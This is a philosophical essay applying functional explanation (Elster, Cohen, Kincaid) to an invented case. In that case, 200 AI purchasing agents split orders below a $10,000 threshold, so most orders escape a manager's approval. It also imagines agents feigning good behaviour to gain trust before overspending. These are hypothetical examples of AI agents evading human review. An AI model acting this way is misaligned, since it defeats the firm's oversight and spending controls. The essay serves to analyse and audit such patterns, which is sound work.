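# Functional explanation and the missing-mechanism objection: when an AI collective can be said to have a misaligned aim

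## Explaining a pattern by its effects, and what an AI collective is

A functional explanation says why a pattern exists or persists by citing one of its effects. Social scientists have long explained practices this way, often by the needs of a whole society or class. Marx, for example, thought that the state served to promote the interests of the ruling class (*Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*). The social theorist Jon Elster distrusted such explanations, complaining that they "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Methodological Individualism*). A similar question now arises about groups of AI agents, programs that take actions of their own to carry out tasks for people. Some researchers, including Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, worry that several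 simple agents might inadvertently form a larger one with goals that none of them has.

In an invented example, a firm hands its purchasing to 200 AI agents. Each agent takes requests from one department, finds a supplier and places the order, then logs it in a shared record that all the agents can read. Orders of $10,000 or more wait a few days for a human manager's approval, while smaller orders go straight through. In the first weeks, a request for $36,000 worth of laptops becomes one order, which goes to the manager. Some months later, the same request becomes four orders of $9,000, and hardly any orders reach the manager. The agents' instructions don't mention splitting orders, and their working notes never list avoiding approval as a goal.

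A manager who discovers this may well conclude that the agents are trying to avoid review. That conclusion is natural and could be right, but what would make it true? The instructions and notes do not settle this, because the conclusion is about the 200 agents together, and perhaps a group can have an aim that appears in no member's notes. The near-disappearance of review does not settle it either, because many things have regular effects that nobody is aiming at.

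### Causal, intentional and functional explanation

In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) distinguishes three kinds of explanation. He says that physics uses only causal explanation, biology adds functional explanation, and the social sciences add intentional explanation. He also holds that all explanation is ultimately causal, because to explain something is to cite an earlier cause. On this view, intentional and functional explanations describe special ways in which causes can work.

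A plain causal explanation might be that a car went off the road because the surface was slippery. Nobody intended the accident, and the accident did nothing to keep the surface slippery.

When an older child throws a tantrum to get its way, the explanation is intentional. The child wishes to get its way and believes that a tantrum will work. Getting its way would come after the tantrum, but the wish exists beforehand and so can be an ordinary cause. The explanation still holds if the parents stand firm and the child gets nothing.

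A baby may at first cry simply because something hurts. If crying also brings the parents, the baby may come to cry more than it otherwise would. Elster (2015), in *Reinforcement and selection*, sees no reason to think that infants first notice this benefit and then cry at will to obtain it. In that case, an actual effect of earlier crying, the parents' response, helps to explain later crying. This is a functional explanation, and the causal path by which a pattern's effect helps to maintain or spread the pattern is a feedback loop. Elster (1983), in *Explaining Technical Change*, includes this loop among five conditions for such explanations. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in his course comments *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), distinguishes functional explanations, which cite actual effects, from intentional ones, which cite anticipated effects.

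Functional explanation cannot account for the first occurrence of a behaviour, which needs some other explanation. The parents' arrival cannot explain the first cry, for example, because that cry had not yet had any effects when it began. Elster therefore allows explanation by consequences only for recurrent behaviour, where the results of one occasion can make the next more likely.

Any of the three kinds of explanation might fit the purchasing agents. A software update may have capped the order form at $9,999, so that large requests now come out in pieces. The cap would then be the cause, and the missing reviews would play no part in the explanation. Or one agent may have worked out that small orders never reach the manager, split orders to keep them away from him, and passed the method on in messages that nobody at the firm has read. That explanation would be intentional. A functional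 explanation might be that an agent once split an order by chance, and the parts arrived quickly because no manager had to approve them. Other agents, searching the shared record for orders that had gone well, then copied the format. Even if no agent ever took the manager into account, escaping review would help explain why splitting spread, though not why the first order was split.

The word "function" has another use that is easily confused with this one. Araújo and Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, distinguish asking why a thing is there from asking how something works. Somebody who tightens a loose screw with a knife gives the knife a function in that job, but knives do not exist because they tighten screws. Similarly, an engineer who maps the firm's purchasing could correctly write that order-splitting keeps goods moving while the manager is on holiday. That would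 describe what splitting contributes to the system, but not why the agents split orders. The explanation for why they do it must come from the pattern's history. Philosophers call an effect that led to a pattern being copied or kept a "selected effect".

The sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, wanted to stop his colleagues from confusing people's motives with the consequences of what they do. He defines a function as an objective consequence that helps a specified unit, such as a person, a group or a whole society, to adjust or adapt. A function is manifest if the participants intend and recognise it, and latent if they do neither. His best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony does not bring rain, but it periodically gathers scattered members of the group for a common activity. This may reinforce the group's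 identity, which would be the ceremony's latent function. Merton offered this analysis as an improvement on dismissing the ceremony as superstition or inertia, and it is surely better at prompting researchers to look for overlooked consequences. But a consequence can meet his definition of a latent function without being the reason the ceremony persists, so it would take a further argument to show that the ceremony persists because of it.

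Escape from review may be a latent function of order-splitting for the agents but not for the firm, since fewer reviews may help the agents finish their tasks while leaving the firm worse off. Merton's mention of a specified unit is a reminder to distinguish the two. The term "latent" is also rather coarse. Araújo and Ochoa complain that Merton used it for effects that were variously unintended, unrecognised, unanticipated, unofficial or undisclosed, and that an effect nobody recognises is very rare. An agent might record in its notes that small orders clear faster, yet give a different reason for splitting them. The agent would then have recognised the effect without intending it, and an auditor would want to know that.

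### Collectives, goal-holders and aims

In the rest of this report, an AI collective is a group of AI agents whose actions affect one another through messages, shared records, markets or common training. The purchasing agents qualify because they read and write the same record. Two hundred copies of one program in 200 unconnected firms would not qualify, even if every copy split its orders, unless, for example, the developer kept retraining them all on their pooled results. A collective needs no leader or common objective, and calling a group a collective does not settle whether it has an aim.

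A goal-holder is an agent, human or AI, that represents an end and acts to bring it about. The child with the tantrum is a goal-holder. If an agent set out to keep orders away from the manager, it was a goal-holder too.

An aim is an end that steers a system's behaviour, so that the system corrects errors and finds other routes when something blocks it. Araújo and Ochoa similarly describe goal-directed behaviour by its persistence (it returns to its course after a disturbance) and its plasticity (it reaches the same end by different means and from different starting points). On their account, a group can show both without representing its own goal. A collective might therefore have an aim even if it contains no goal-holder for that aim, so the manager's suspicion is worth taking seriously. Suppose the firm lowers the threshold to $5,000 and the orders shrink to fit, then it forbids splitting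 and the agents turn to monthly subscriptions, which never trigger approval. The collective would at least appear to have an aim. Jørgensen and colleagues formally develop a different approach, which credits a group with agency when we can predict its joint actions well by treating them as rational and goal-directed.

An aim is misaligned if it conflicts with what the people responsible for the system intend or would accept. The definition includes what they would accept because a manager who looked into the split orders might decide that the threshold had always been too low.

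Other writers use "misalignment" differently enough to cause confusion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports simulations with groups of agents that all run on the same language model. At each step, the researchers pick one agent at random, tell it everyone else's opinion and ask which of two opinions it supports. A group that drifts to one opinion when it starts evenly split can end up at the opposite opinion when it starts from a different split, and the study counts this as collective misalignment. With one pair of opinions, on gender self-identification and biological sex classification, the effect appeared in groups of 50 agents running on Gemma-3 27B but not with Llama 3.1 8B. The study compares the group with its own behaviour from an even split rather than with what the operators want, and its definition does not require the group to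 have an aim.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individually aligned agents can form a misaligned collective. It also acknowledges that the studies behind this claim use different notions of alignment, and that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Readers who see the phrase "collective misalignment" should therefore check what the group departed from before inferring anything about its goals.

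### Harm, explanation and aim

The manager's conclusion that the agents are trying to avoid review runs together three claims:

1. The group's behaviour does harm. Large sums leave the firm without a human check.
2. The harmful effect explains the behaviour. The agents go on splitting orders because split orders escape the check.
3. The group aims at the harm. Escaping the check steers what the agents do together, and they would find another way if splitting stopped working.

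The argument that an AI collective has a misaligned aim depends on inferring first that a pattern in its behavior is explained by the harm it causes, and then that this explanation shows the collective has an aim. Both inferences are easy to make without noticing.

Harm is fairly easy to establish, since an auditor can add up the orders that nobody reviewed, but it can occur even when every agent behaves well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to social dilemmas, situations in which everyone ends up worse off when each party makes the choice that is best for itself. Competent agents that faithfully serve their own users can then produce poor results for everyone. If all 200 purchasing agents rushed to buy before a price rise and drained the firm's cash, each would have served its department, and nobody would suppose that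 the group wanted the firm to run out of money.

Errors in the step from harm to explanation are harder to notice. One of Wright's students recalled an advertisement, she thought for a breakfast cereal, that cited a finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. She suspected that social class accounted for the link. Wright replied that the finding, even if sound, was only a claim about the effects of breakfast. To explain why children eat breakfast by their results at school, someone would have to show how doing well at school leads to children eating breakfast. Similarly, it may be more efficient for customers to monitor waiters than for the owner to do it, but Elster does not think tipping norms exist for that reason.

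The purchasing agents could easily be a case of this. Suppose suppliers keep little stock, so small orders arrive sooner whether or not a manager looks at them, and the agents copy whichever orders arrived soonest. Escape from review would then be a by-product that played no part in the pattern's spread, though the unreviewed spending would be just as large.

Even a genuine functional explanation may not establish an aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Friedrich Hayek's description of how a path forms in a wood. One person picks the route with the least resistance and, by walking it, makes it slightly easier for the next person, who is then more likely to choose it too. The path persists because of its effect on walkers, but they are only trying to get through the wood, not to make a path. Agents that copy a format from the shared record could be in the same position. Each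 is trying to obtain laptops or chairs, and the format spreads partly because it escapes review, but escaping review may not be an aim of the agents or the collective.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) illustrates group-level goals with hypothetical moderation bots on a large social network that "subtly but systematically manipulate" users' political views, although each bot is programmed only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted content. Apart from the word "manipulate", which implies an aim, the example describes only an effect, a shift in users' views. Posts that hold people's attention may happen to shift their views as well, in which case the shift is a by-product of engagement and a collective goal adds nothing to the explanation. The report adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule of ascribing goals only where doing so helps with prediction. It applies the rule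 to a termite colony, whose behaviour is easier to predict if one treats building a mound as the colony's goal, though no single termite need have that goal. The rule can be applied to the bots without finding out how the shift in users' views came about.

A collective can also have a misaligned aim without causing harm, because an aim can exist without being achieved. The Hopi hold their ceremony to bring rain, but the ceremony does not bring it. Similarly, the purchasing agents might together aim to escape review while an accounting program, unknown to them, adds up the pieces and sends every total to the manager. The collective would then have a misaligned aim but would not yet have harmed the firm.

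The effect the firm should expect from a remedy depends on which of the claims are true. Suppose it starts adding up orders by department and week and sends the totals for approval. That deals with the harm whichever claims are true, at least for now. If splitting continued because it escaped review, the habit should also fade, though perhaps slowly while the agents keep copying from old entries in the record. If the agents together aim to escape review, the firm should expect them to look for a way around the new rule.

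## Elster's objection: the effect must maintain its own cause

If the manager says that the agents go on splitting orders because split orders escape review, he is explaining a pattern by its effect. Elster's *Explaining Technical Change* sets out what has to be true for such an explanation to work. As Araújo and Ochoa quote the passage, an effect on some group explains a pattern of behaviour if and only if:

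1. The pattern has the effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. Those who produce the pattern do not intend the effect.
4. The members of the group do not recognise the effect, or at least do not recognise that the pattern causes it.
5. The effect maintains the pattern through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, traces the first four conditions to Merton and the feedback loop to another sociologist, Arthur Stinchcombe. He also discusses an explanation by the political scientist Morris Fiorina that shows how the conditions fit together. The pattern is the growth of American federal agencies, and the effect is that members of Congress win re-election. Voters who have trouble with an agency ask their representative for help, and representatives who handle these requests well gain votes.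 This work leaves them less time for legislation and oversight, so they hand more decisions to the agencies. The agencies grow, more voters have trouble with them, and representatives get more chances to help. Fiorina may be wrong about Congress, but he explains how re-election would lead back to bigger agencies.

Elster complains that many functional explanations leave this part out. Their proponents show, at best, that a practice has an unplanned benefit, and then write as if the loop followed automatically. He first says that they have "postulated" the loop, then decides that "tacitly presupposed" is the better term. Araújo and Ochoa call this the "missing mechanism" critique and cite Raphael van Riel's chapter "In Search for Missing Mechanisms" in *Social Functions in Philosophy*, edited by Hufendiek, James and van Riel (2020). The objection is that, even if the benefit is real, the explanation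 doesn't show how it keeps the practice going.

### Why each case must show its own loop

Elster's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Effects come after their causes.
2. An effect can therefore help to explain a pattern only through a feedback loop.
3. Biology has a general loop of this kind, natural selection.
4. Social life has no general loop.
5. Anyone who explains a social pattern by its effect must therefore show the loop for that pattern.

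The need for a feedback loop is little disputed. Even Ylikoski, who criticises most of Elster's other conditions, accepts it. The disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence for the loop, and the arguments rest mostly on a comparison with biology.

Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* gives a deliberately simple model of natural selection. Mutations occur at random with respect to what the organism needs. Elster compares them to misprints. Breaking a typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints, but it will not make each one more likely to correct the author's mistakes. An organism with a mutation that helps it reproduce leaves more descendants, and the mutation spreads until the whole population has it. Since this can happen to any inherited feature that affects reproduction, Elster thinks a biologist may assume that a given feature has a function until somebody shows that it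 does not. He borrows Kant's term "regulative idea" for this working assumption.

Elster thinks sociologists are not entitled to the same assumption, because no comparable process operates throughout social life. A custom may last for centuries despite harming a town, or die out despite helping it. Elster accepts that functional explanation is sometimes useful in sociology, but he denies that unrecognised benefits *typically* explain the practices that produce them. He therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever offers such an explanation.

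Ylikoski thinks this is too easy on biologists. Not every trait exists because of selection for what it does, so the general theory doesn't establish that there is a loop in a particular case. That seems right, but it justifies a stricter standard for biology rather than a looser one for sociology. His comparison with ordinary causal explanations is a bigger problem for Elster, who doesn't require them always to specify a mechanism, although people can be as wrong about causes as about functions. If we can sometimes accept that one thing causes another before we know how, perhaps we can also accept some functional explanations before we know the mechanism, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in defence of Marx.

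Elster himself accepts one social process that resembles natural selection. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he says there can be "no objection" to explaining market behaviour by competition between firms. Suppose that a few bakeries start baking at night, one of them because its owner cannot sleep. They have fresh bread in the morning and make more money. Over the years some of the other bakeries close, until most of those left bake at night. Profit is an effect of night baking, and it keeps the practice going by keeping those bakeries open. Wright, in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, points out that market selection works through the choices of managers, owners, buyers and sellers. It still supports a functional explanation because nobody needs to have chosen the profitable practice for its profits.

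Elster wants to see mechanisms "at the individual level". *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* (2022) agrees with him that functional explanations are especially hard to test and that mechanisms can help. It denies that this supports methodological individualism, the view that social explanations must come down to what individuals do. This disagreement could affect an audit of the purchasing agents. Suppose the search tool for the shared record lists the fastest orders first, so the agents mostly see and copy split orders. An auditor could establish this by changing how the tool sorts its results, without reconstructing what any agent was considering.

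An AI collective may well contain several feedback loops, since its agents can copy one another, learn from rewards or compete for work. This makes a functional explanation more plausible than it would be for an isolated custom, but it does not show that any of those loops includes the effect that worries the auditor.

### Losses now for gains later

Elster also objects to how some functional explanations treat time. Suppose a government raises taxes on factory owners. A Marxist who believes that the state serves the owners can say that the tax will benefit them in the long run, because it pays for schools that train their workers. If the government had cut the tax, he could have said that the cut benefited them at once. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1984), Elster quotes a remark that any argument "can be turned to any effect by juggling with the time scale". A student in Wright's course reports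 a similar complaint about changing the beneficiary. It is hard to refute a writer who can choose after the fact whether a policy serves the individual capitalist's profits, the capitalist class, or the legitimacy of capital as a whole.

People can make the same move with claims about AI agents. They can say that the purchasing agents split an order to escape review, and that the agents send a large order to the manager to win his trust and escape review later. No record of orders could count against someone who accepts both readings. To make the claim testable, that person would have to say beforehand how long the good behaviour will last or what will end it.

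The other complaint is that functional explanation cannot explain accepting a loss now for a gain later. In Elster's model, a mutation spreads only if it helps the organisms that carry it in current conditions. A harmful mutation does not spread, even if it would make a very useful one possible some generations later. A population therefore improves by small steps until every available step would make it worse, and it stays there even if a much better design exists. Chance sometimes produces a better design anyway. A duplicated gene might mutate into a useless form and later into a superior one, but Elster insists that the superior form would be a consequence of the duplication and not its function. People can plan to take a loss for a later gain because they can act on what they expect.

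Elster applies this to the state. If the state persists because of what it does for capitalists, policies that hurt capitalists should weaken or change the state before any long-term benefit arrives. A theorist who appeals to the long-term benefit needs evidence that somebody foresaw it. Without that evidence, Elster says, the theorist ends up with a conspiratorial view of history.

This is probably too strict as a general rule, because some loops take longer. If the firm compared its agents once a year and copied the settings of those with the best annual results, a habit that slowed agents down in January but saved more time by December could spread without anybody planning it. But the gain would have to come within the year. Suppose the agents send every large order to the manager for two years, until he trusts them and raises the threshold to $50,000, and then start buying things he would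 have refused. During those two years, any agent that split its orders would have looked faster, so annual copying should have favoured splitting. Either the agents were patient for some unrelated reason, such as a strict instruction that later lapsed, or a goal-holder planned this. Elster was dismissive of hidden planners in the history of capitalism, but an AI agent can make a plan and pass it on in messages, so an auditor who saw this pattern would have good reason to look for a planner.

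### Must nobody intend or recognise the effect?

Elster excludes intended effects because they can be explained without a loop. If the agents split orders to avoid the manager, for example, their intention explains the splitting. But his conditions also exclude cases where a loop operates even though people know about the effect. As Araújo and Ochoa point out, he even rejects ordinary learning from rewards as an example, because the learner has to recognise that the behaviour brings the reward. The crying baby qualifies only because it presumably does not notice the connection.

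Araújo and Ochoa call the requirement that effects be unintended and unrecognised "an enormous mistake". Very few explanations could satisfy it, because effects rarely escape everyone's notice. They also think that it protects bad explanations. If nobody is supposed to know about a benefit, people's ignorance of it doesn't count against the explanation, and it becomes tempting to suppose that the beneficiaries have a secret agenda. In their view, this is how a generation of sociologists came to regard functional explanations as something like conspiracy theories. Elster's own example of competing firms may not meet the requirement either, because a baker who stays in business may know that night baking is profitable.

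Ylikoski reaches a similar conclusion, that the condition about recognition is redundant, using the example of Congress. Suppose representatives realize that bigger agencies help them keep their seats. If they don't act on this knowledge, it doesn't affect the agencies' growth. If they do act on it, they now intend the effect, and the condition about intention already covers the case.

He then argues that even the condition about intention is unnecessary. Representatives who expand the agencies on purpose may speed up the growth, but the same loop is at work, and without it they could not win votes this way. This argument is less convincing, because representatives who wrongly believed that bigger agencies won votes might still expand them, and their belief would then explain the growth without a loop. Ylikoski's own definitions deal with this difficulty better. Like Wright, he distinguishes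 intentional from functional explanations by whether they cite anticipated or actual effects, but he adds that an explanation can be both, when people see what their earlier actions led to and act on what they have seen. The explanation of the growth would then be only intentional if the representatives were mistaken, and both intentional and functional if they were well informed.

Ylikoski uses this distinction against one of Elster's examples. Scientists apply to the Department of Defense for money to do research that they would have done anyway. The department approves only some applications, so the research that gets done comes to suit the military, though no scientist meant it to. Elster describes this as a kind of artificial selection. Ylikoski replies that the department chooses projects by the results it expects, not by the results they have had, so the explanation is an intentional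 one that rests on the department's intention rather than the scientists'. An auditor could make the corresponding mistake with the purchasing agents by searching all 200 sets of notes for a motive when the motive belonged to a software supplier that chose the agents' settings.

The requirement that the effect benefit a group is also open to objection. Elster defines a benefit as something the group's members always want more of. Ylikoski repeats a counterexample of Cohen's, in which an air force flies suicide missions that inspire reckless young people to enlist and fly more of them. The loop keeps the missions going, though nobody need benefit from them. Viruses similarly spread without benefiting their hosts. Dropping the requirement makes the account easier to apply to AI agents, since it is far from clear that a purchasing agent wants anything. A format, for example, can spread because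 agents copy it, whether or not it benefits them.

Some defenders of Marx concede that his particular functional explanations are defective but say that Elster's objection to functional explanation in principle works only against a caricature of it. The charge has some force against the conditions on benefit, intention and recognition, which would rule out many sensible explanations, but much less against the demand for a feedback loop. Even Araújo and Ochoa, who want to drop talk of hidden loops altogether, require a history of selection or reinforcement through which the effect led to the pattern being there.

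### The conditions applied to order-splitting

In the version of the example where splitting begins by chance and spreads by copying, the pattern is splitting and its effect is clearly escape from review. It is less clear who benefits. The departments get their laptops sooner, and the agents finish sooner, if that counts as a benefit to an agent, but the firm loses a check on its spending.

On Elster's account, the choice of group matters because the feedback loop has to pass through the group. If the group is the agents, the loop is fairly short. Agents that escape review deliver early, and early delivery gets their format copied. If the group is the departments, their satisfaction must somehow lead to more splitting. Perhaps department heads praise the fastest agents and the firm gives those agents more of the work. If nothing like that happens, the departments still benefit from splitting,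 but their benefit does not explain it.

The manager who discovers that hardly any orders reach him is in much the same position as the sociologists Elster criticises. He knows what splitting does and who gains from it, but he does not know whether escaping review keeps the splitting going. Even if he proved that the agents copy one another, he would not know this, since they might be copying split orders only because suppliers ship small orders faster.

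The working notes are better evidence than sociologists usually have, but they may not settle whether the agents intend or recognise the effect. Ylikoski distinguishes three ways a consequence can be unintended. A person may weigh it without acting for its sake, foresee it and disregard it, or not foresee it at all.

Agents' notes could show any of these. One agent might write that splitting the order will keep it from the manager, a drawback that early delivery justifies. Another might mention the missed approval once and then discuss only delivery dates, while a third never mentions approval. None of them split the order to avoid the manager, so Elster's condition on intention holds for all three. His condition on recognition fails for the first two, which saw what would happen, even if all three copied the format from the same entry in the record. The firm would have its own reasons to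 tell these agents apart, since the first may need only an instruction to give the missed approval more weight, whereas the third may not have connected splitting with approval.

An agent may also recognise the effect only later. It might split an order with only the delivery date in mind, then see in the record that nobody approved it. If it keeps splitting orders purely for speed, this discovery doesn't change the explanation of its behaviour. If it starts splitting them because nobody will check them, the explanation becomes partly intentional, though other agents may still be copying the format without any thought of avoiding checks.

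With 200 agents, it also matters which of them know. Ylikoski asks how many people would have to recognise the social effects of the Hopi ceremony, and what standing they would need, for their knowledge to help keep it going. He adds that people might recognise those effects at some times and forget them at others while the ceremony continued. Fifty purchasing agents that notice the missed approvals may have little influence if no other agent copies their orders. A single agent that notices and writes the template the others use could account for most of the splitting. And if each agent starts every task with blank notes, the knowledge may be lost while the format survives in the record.

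A remark in the notes that splitting avoids the manager is good evidence that the agent recognised the effect, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it did not, because an agent may not write down everything that influences it. Even complete notes would describe only what an agent considered when it placed an order, and the loop depends on what happened afterwards. An auditor would therefore have to follow the split orders forward and check whether escaping review made other agents more likely to copy them.

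## Whether a functional explanation can stand before its mechanism is known

An auditor who follows split orders forward through the shared record may need months to find the loop. The firm would probably like to know sooner whether escaping review keeps the splitting going. Cohen thought that people can know a functional explanation is true before they find its mechanism. Elster disagreed, and the two argued about it in print during the 1980s.

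Cohen starts from the difference between asking why something exists and asking how it came to exist. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, one of Wright's students quotes his argument that we can correctly say a species of giraffe developed long necks because they are useful for feeding, without saying how that usefulness led to the necks. Before Darwin, naturalists could see that animals' bodies suited the way they lived, and many concluded that animals have such features because the features are useful. Lamarck was right that usefulness had something to do with giraffes' long necks, even though he was wrong about the mechanism, which he thought was that animals that stretch for leaves pass on longer necks to their young.

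But the history supports Cohen less than it seems to. Many of those naturalists did have a mechanism in mind, a creator who foresaw what each animal would need, and this belief was part of why they were confident. We also need hindsight to tell which features they were right about.

### Consequence laws

Cohen agrees with Elster that an event's later effects cannot explain it. He therefore cites something that is already true beforehand, namely that the pattern *would* have a certain effect. A consequence law connects this fact to the pattern. With E for the pattern and F for the effect, the explanation runs:

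1. Whenever E would bring about F, E comes about. (This is the consequence law.)
2. In this case, E would bring about F.
3. Therefore, in this case, E comes about.

Fishing magic is an example. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski reported that the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific used magic when they fished on the dangerous open sea, but not in the sheltered lagoon. Stinchcombe drew on Malinowski's work to argue that societies concentrate magic where they have least control over what happens, and that magic serves to reduce anxiety, whatever reasons the islanders may give. In Cohen's terms, E is a fishing ritual and F is a calmer crew. The law would be that whenever a ritual would calm a crew, the crew comes to have one. On the open sea a ritual would calm the crews, so they have rituals. Crews in the lagoon are already calm, so the law gives no reason to expect rituals there.

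Suppose an anthropologist finds the same pattern on forty other islands. She now has some evidence for the law, but no idea how it works. Perhaps anxious crews caught less and gave up fishing, until most of the remaining crews had rituals. Or perhaps fishers simply repeated whatever had made them feel better. Cohen claims that even before the anthropologist knows which of these happened, she can be justified in saying that crews have rituals because rituals calm them.

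The "would" in the law has to express a causal tendency, like the tendency of salt to dissolve in water, which salt has even while it is in the jar. In elementary logic, "if E, then F" is true whenever E is false. If the law used that kind of "if", every crew without a ritual would automatically meet its condition, and the law would wrongly predict rituals in the lagoon. People could explain why the salt had disappeared in their soup long before anybody knew about ions, so a tendency can explain something before we know the facts that underlie it.

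A tendency can exist before the pattern has ever occurred, so a consequence law could in principle explain even the first ritual, which Elster's feedback loop cannot do. But Cohen's account is hardest to believe for that first ritual. If no crew has ever tried one, how could the fact that it would calm them make any difference, unless somebody guessed that it would? An AI agent might split its first order because similar tricks had worked in training, but then the effects of those earlier tricks would be part of the explanation.

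Cohen wanted consequence laws to defend Marx. Marx held that a society's technology and skills explain its economic structure, but also that the economic structure promotes their growth. Cohen reconciled these claims by saying that a society has a certain economic structure because that structure would promote the growth of its technology and skills. He conceded that Marxists had not yet explained well how this happens, so he needed the explanation to stand before its mechanism was known.

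### Correlation without a loop

Elster answers that a consequence law can be true without explaining anything. Suppose that long voyages frighten crews and also leave them with idle hours, which they fill by making up rituals. Rituals would then appear on the voyages where they would calm people, but only because long voyages produce both the fear and the rituals. Or perhaps fear itself makes people perform rituals, as some people touch wood, and they would carry on even if the rituals never calmed anyone. Fear would then both cause the rituals and make them useful, but their usefulness would not explain why people perform them.

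An auditor could misread the purchasing agents in the same way. She might find that they split an order whenever splitting would keep it from reaching the manager. Only orders of $10,000 or more meet that condition, but these are also the most likely to exceed one supplier's stock. The agents might be splitting them just to get enough laptops.

Cohen answers that we can test such claims by looking for "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances". The anthropologist would look for more crews whom a ritual would calm, and for crews whom it would not. If a relaxed crew on a long voyage also has rituals, idle hours begin to look like the better explanation. A frightened crew that a ritual would not calm would be harder to find. Recent converts to another religion might qualify, but they would differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

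Elizabeth Holzer, a student in Wright's course, worried that researchers who survey a large population for matching cases will produce functional explanations of spurious correlations. That seems right if they collect only matching cases. Cohen also asks for contrasting cases, but he has to rely on history for them. There are very few for his own theory, since societies have rarely moved from one kind of economy to another, and those that have done so influenced one another.

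Functional claims are also harder to test by comparison than ordinary causal claims. We can learn whether rituals calm people by comparing crews that have rituals with crews that don't. Learning whether crews have rituals *because* rituals calm people requires comparing places where rituals have this effect with otherwise similar places where they lack it. *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* attributes the special difficulty of testing functional explanations to their connection with second-order causal claims. In such a claim, one causal relation (rituals calm crews) is itself a cause of something else (crews keep up their rituals).

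Elster may have softened his position. According to Brett Burkhardt, Elster's 1985 work allows a functional explanation if its proponent adds a tentative feedback mechanism, a proposed consequence law or a possible intention. If Burkhardt is right, Elster no longer insisted on a known feedback loop in every case, though he would presumably still have wanted reasons to believe the law.

### Schwartz's defence of functional explanation

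Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Cohen relied on the wrong theory of explanation, namely that we explain something by bringing it under a law. Schwartz thinks Elster's view, that we explain something by showing the mechanism, provides the better defence of functional explanation, although Elster used it to attack Marxist examples.

Requiring a mechanism is attractive because a consequence law may be no better than a falling barometer, which reliably precedes a storm but does not explain it. If explaining means showing a mechanism, a functional explanation with a working loop is as good as any other causal explanation, and nobody has to defend a special kind of law. *Two Qualms about Functionalist Marxism* (1990) also rejects Cohen's model, arguing that explanations cannot conform to it and that, even if they could, they would not help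 clarify the causal core of Marx's theory.

Writing on a mailing list as JKSCHW (2000), Schwartz also complained that Cohen's theory of what makes functional explanations explanatory does not distinguish them from dysfunctional ones. Schwartz acknowledged that Cohen believed some social arrangements do harm, but Cohen's schema works for any effect. If crews had rituals whenever rituals would terrify them, that would also be a consequence law. This may be a defect in a theory of functions, but it need not concern an auditor, who wants to know whether escaping review sustains the splitting, regardless of who benefits.

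Elster also complained that functional explanations describe "action in search of an actor", as if a whole class or society had to be the actor. Schwartz replies that this objection depends on an implausible form of methodological individualism that amounts to denying that social phenomena exist. If he is right, an auditor can say that escaping review sustains the splitting without supposing that the 200 agents have a single mind.

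Schwartz seems right that a functional explanation is true only if there is a loop, and that a regularity is no substitute for one. But Cohen could accept this and still be right about evidence, because we can have good reason to believe that a loop exists without knowing what it consists of. *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* defends the view that establishing a causal claim requires establishing both a correlation and the existence of a mechanism. That standard is stricter than Cohen's, but establishing that a mechanism exists is still easier than describing it. A driver who finds that the engine starts when she turns the key, and never otherwise, knows that something connects the two even if she has never looked under the bonnet. It helps that she can turn the key whenever she likes, whereas an anthropologist mostly cannot experiment on societies.

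### Kincaid's tests

The philosopher Harold Kincaid is more optimistic about testing functional explanations in existing societies. In *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences* (1990), he says that much functionalism is bad science, but he blames the way it has been done rather than functional explanation itself. According to a reader's summary of the paper on AcaWiki, he wants evidence that a social practice has the claimed effect and that it persists because of that effect.

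One of his proposals is to borrow a method from biology and check whether traits vary with their environments. If escaping review sustains the splitting, the size of the pieces should depend on the firm's rules. Each piece should be slightly less than $10,000 at a branch with a $10,000 threshold, and slightly less than $5,000 at a branch with a $5,000 threshold. A branch that reviews nothing should have few split orders.

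Another test is whether the observed trait is the best solution to some problem. If it is, and selection tends to produce the best solution, we have some reason to think the trait exists because it solves the problem. An agent that wants to get $36,000 worth of laptops past the manager in as few orders as possible needs four, because three would have to average $12,000 each. The purchasing agents do place four orders, but a $9,999 cap on the order form could produce the same four. The test also assumes that selection is at work, which is much of what Elster wanted people to show.

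The comparison between branches seems more useful, because it could more easily count against the explanation. Elster's worry about common causes still applies, since a branch with a low threshold may also have smaller suppliers. Kincaid recommends controlling for such causes and notes that complicated cases may need more sophisticated models or statistics. The auditor might, for example, compare only branches that use the same suppliers, but she can control only for causes she has thought of.

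### Rerunning an AI collective

A firm can come close to rerunning the history of its purchasing agents with one condition changed, whereas nobody can rerun the history of the Trobriand Islands with rituals that fail to calm people. Suppose the firm has saved the agents' models, instructions and notes, along with the shared record, from the week when the agents had split only a few orders. It can start many copies of the collective from that point. In half of them, the rules stay the same. In the other half, the software adds up the pieces of each split order and holds them for the manager, so splitting no longer avoids review.

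If splitting spreads in the copies with the old rules and dies out in the others, then escaping review affects whether it spreads. Second-order claims like this are very hard to test in societies. Elster's common causes are much less of a worry in the reruns, because suppliers have the same stock and ship small orders just as fast in all the copies. The firm would also have learned that escaping review matters without finding out whether the agents copy one another's orders or adjust to their own results, so reruns support Cohen on this point.

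The firm would not have learned whether anyone planned the splitting. An agent that wanted to avoid the manager might split an order, find that the manager saw the pieces anyway, and give up. Under the old rules, the same agent would succeed and might recommend splitting to the others. The results could look the same as if the agents had blindly copied fast orders.

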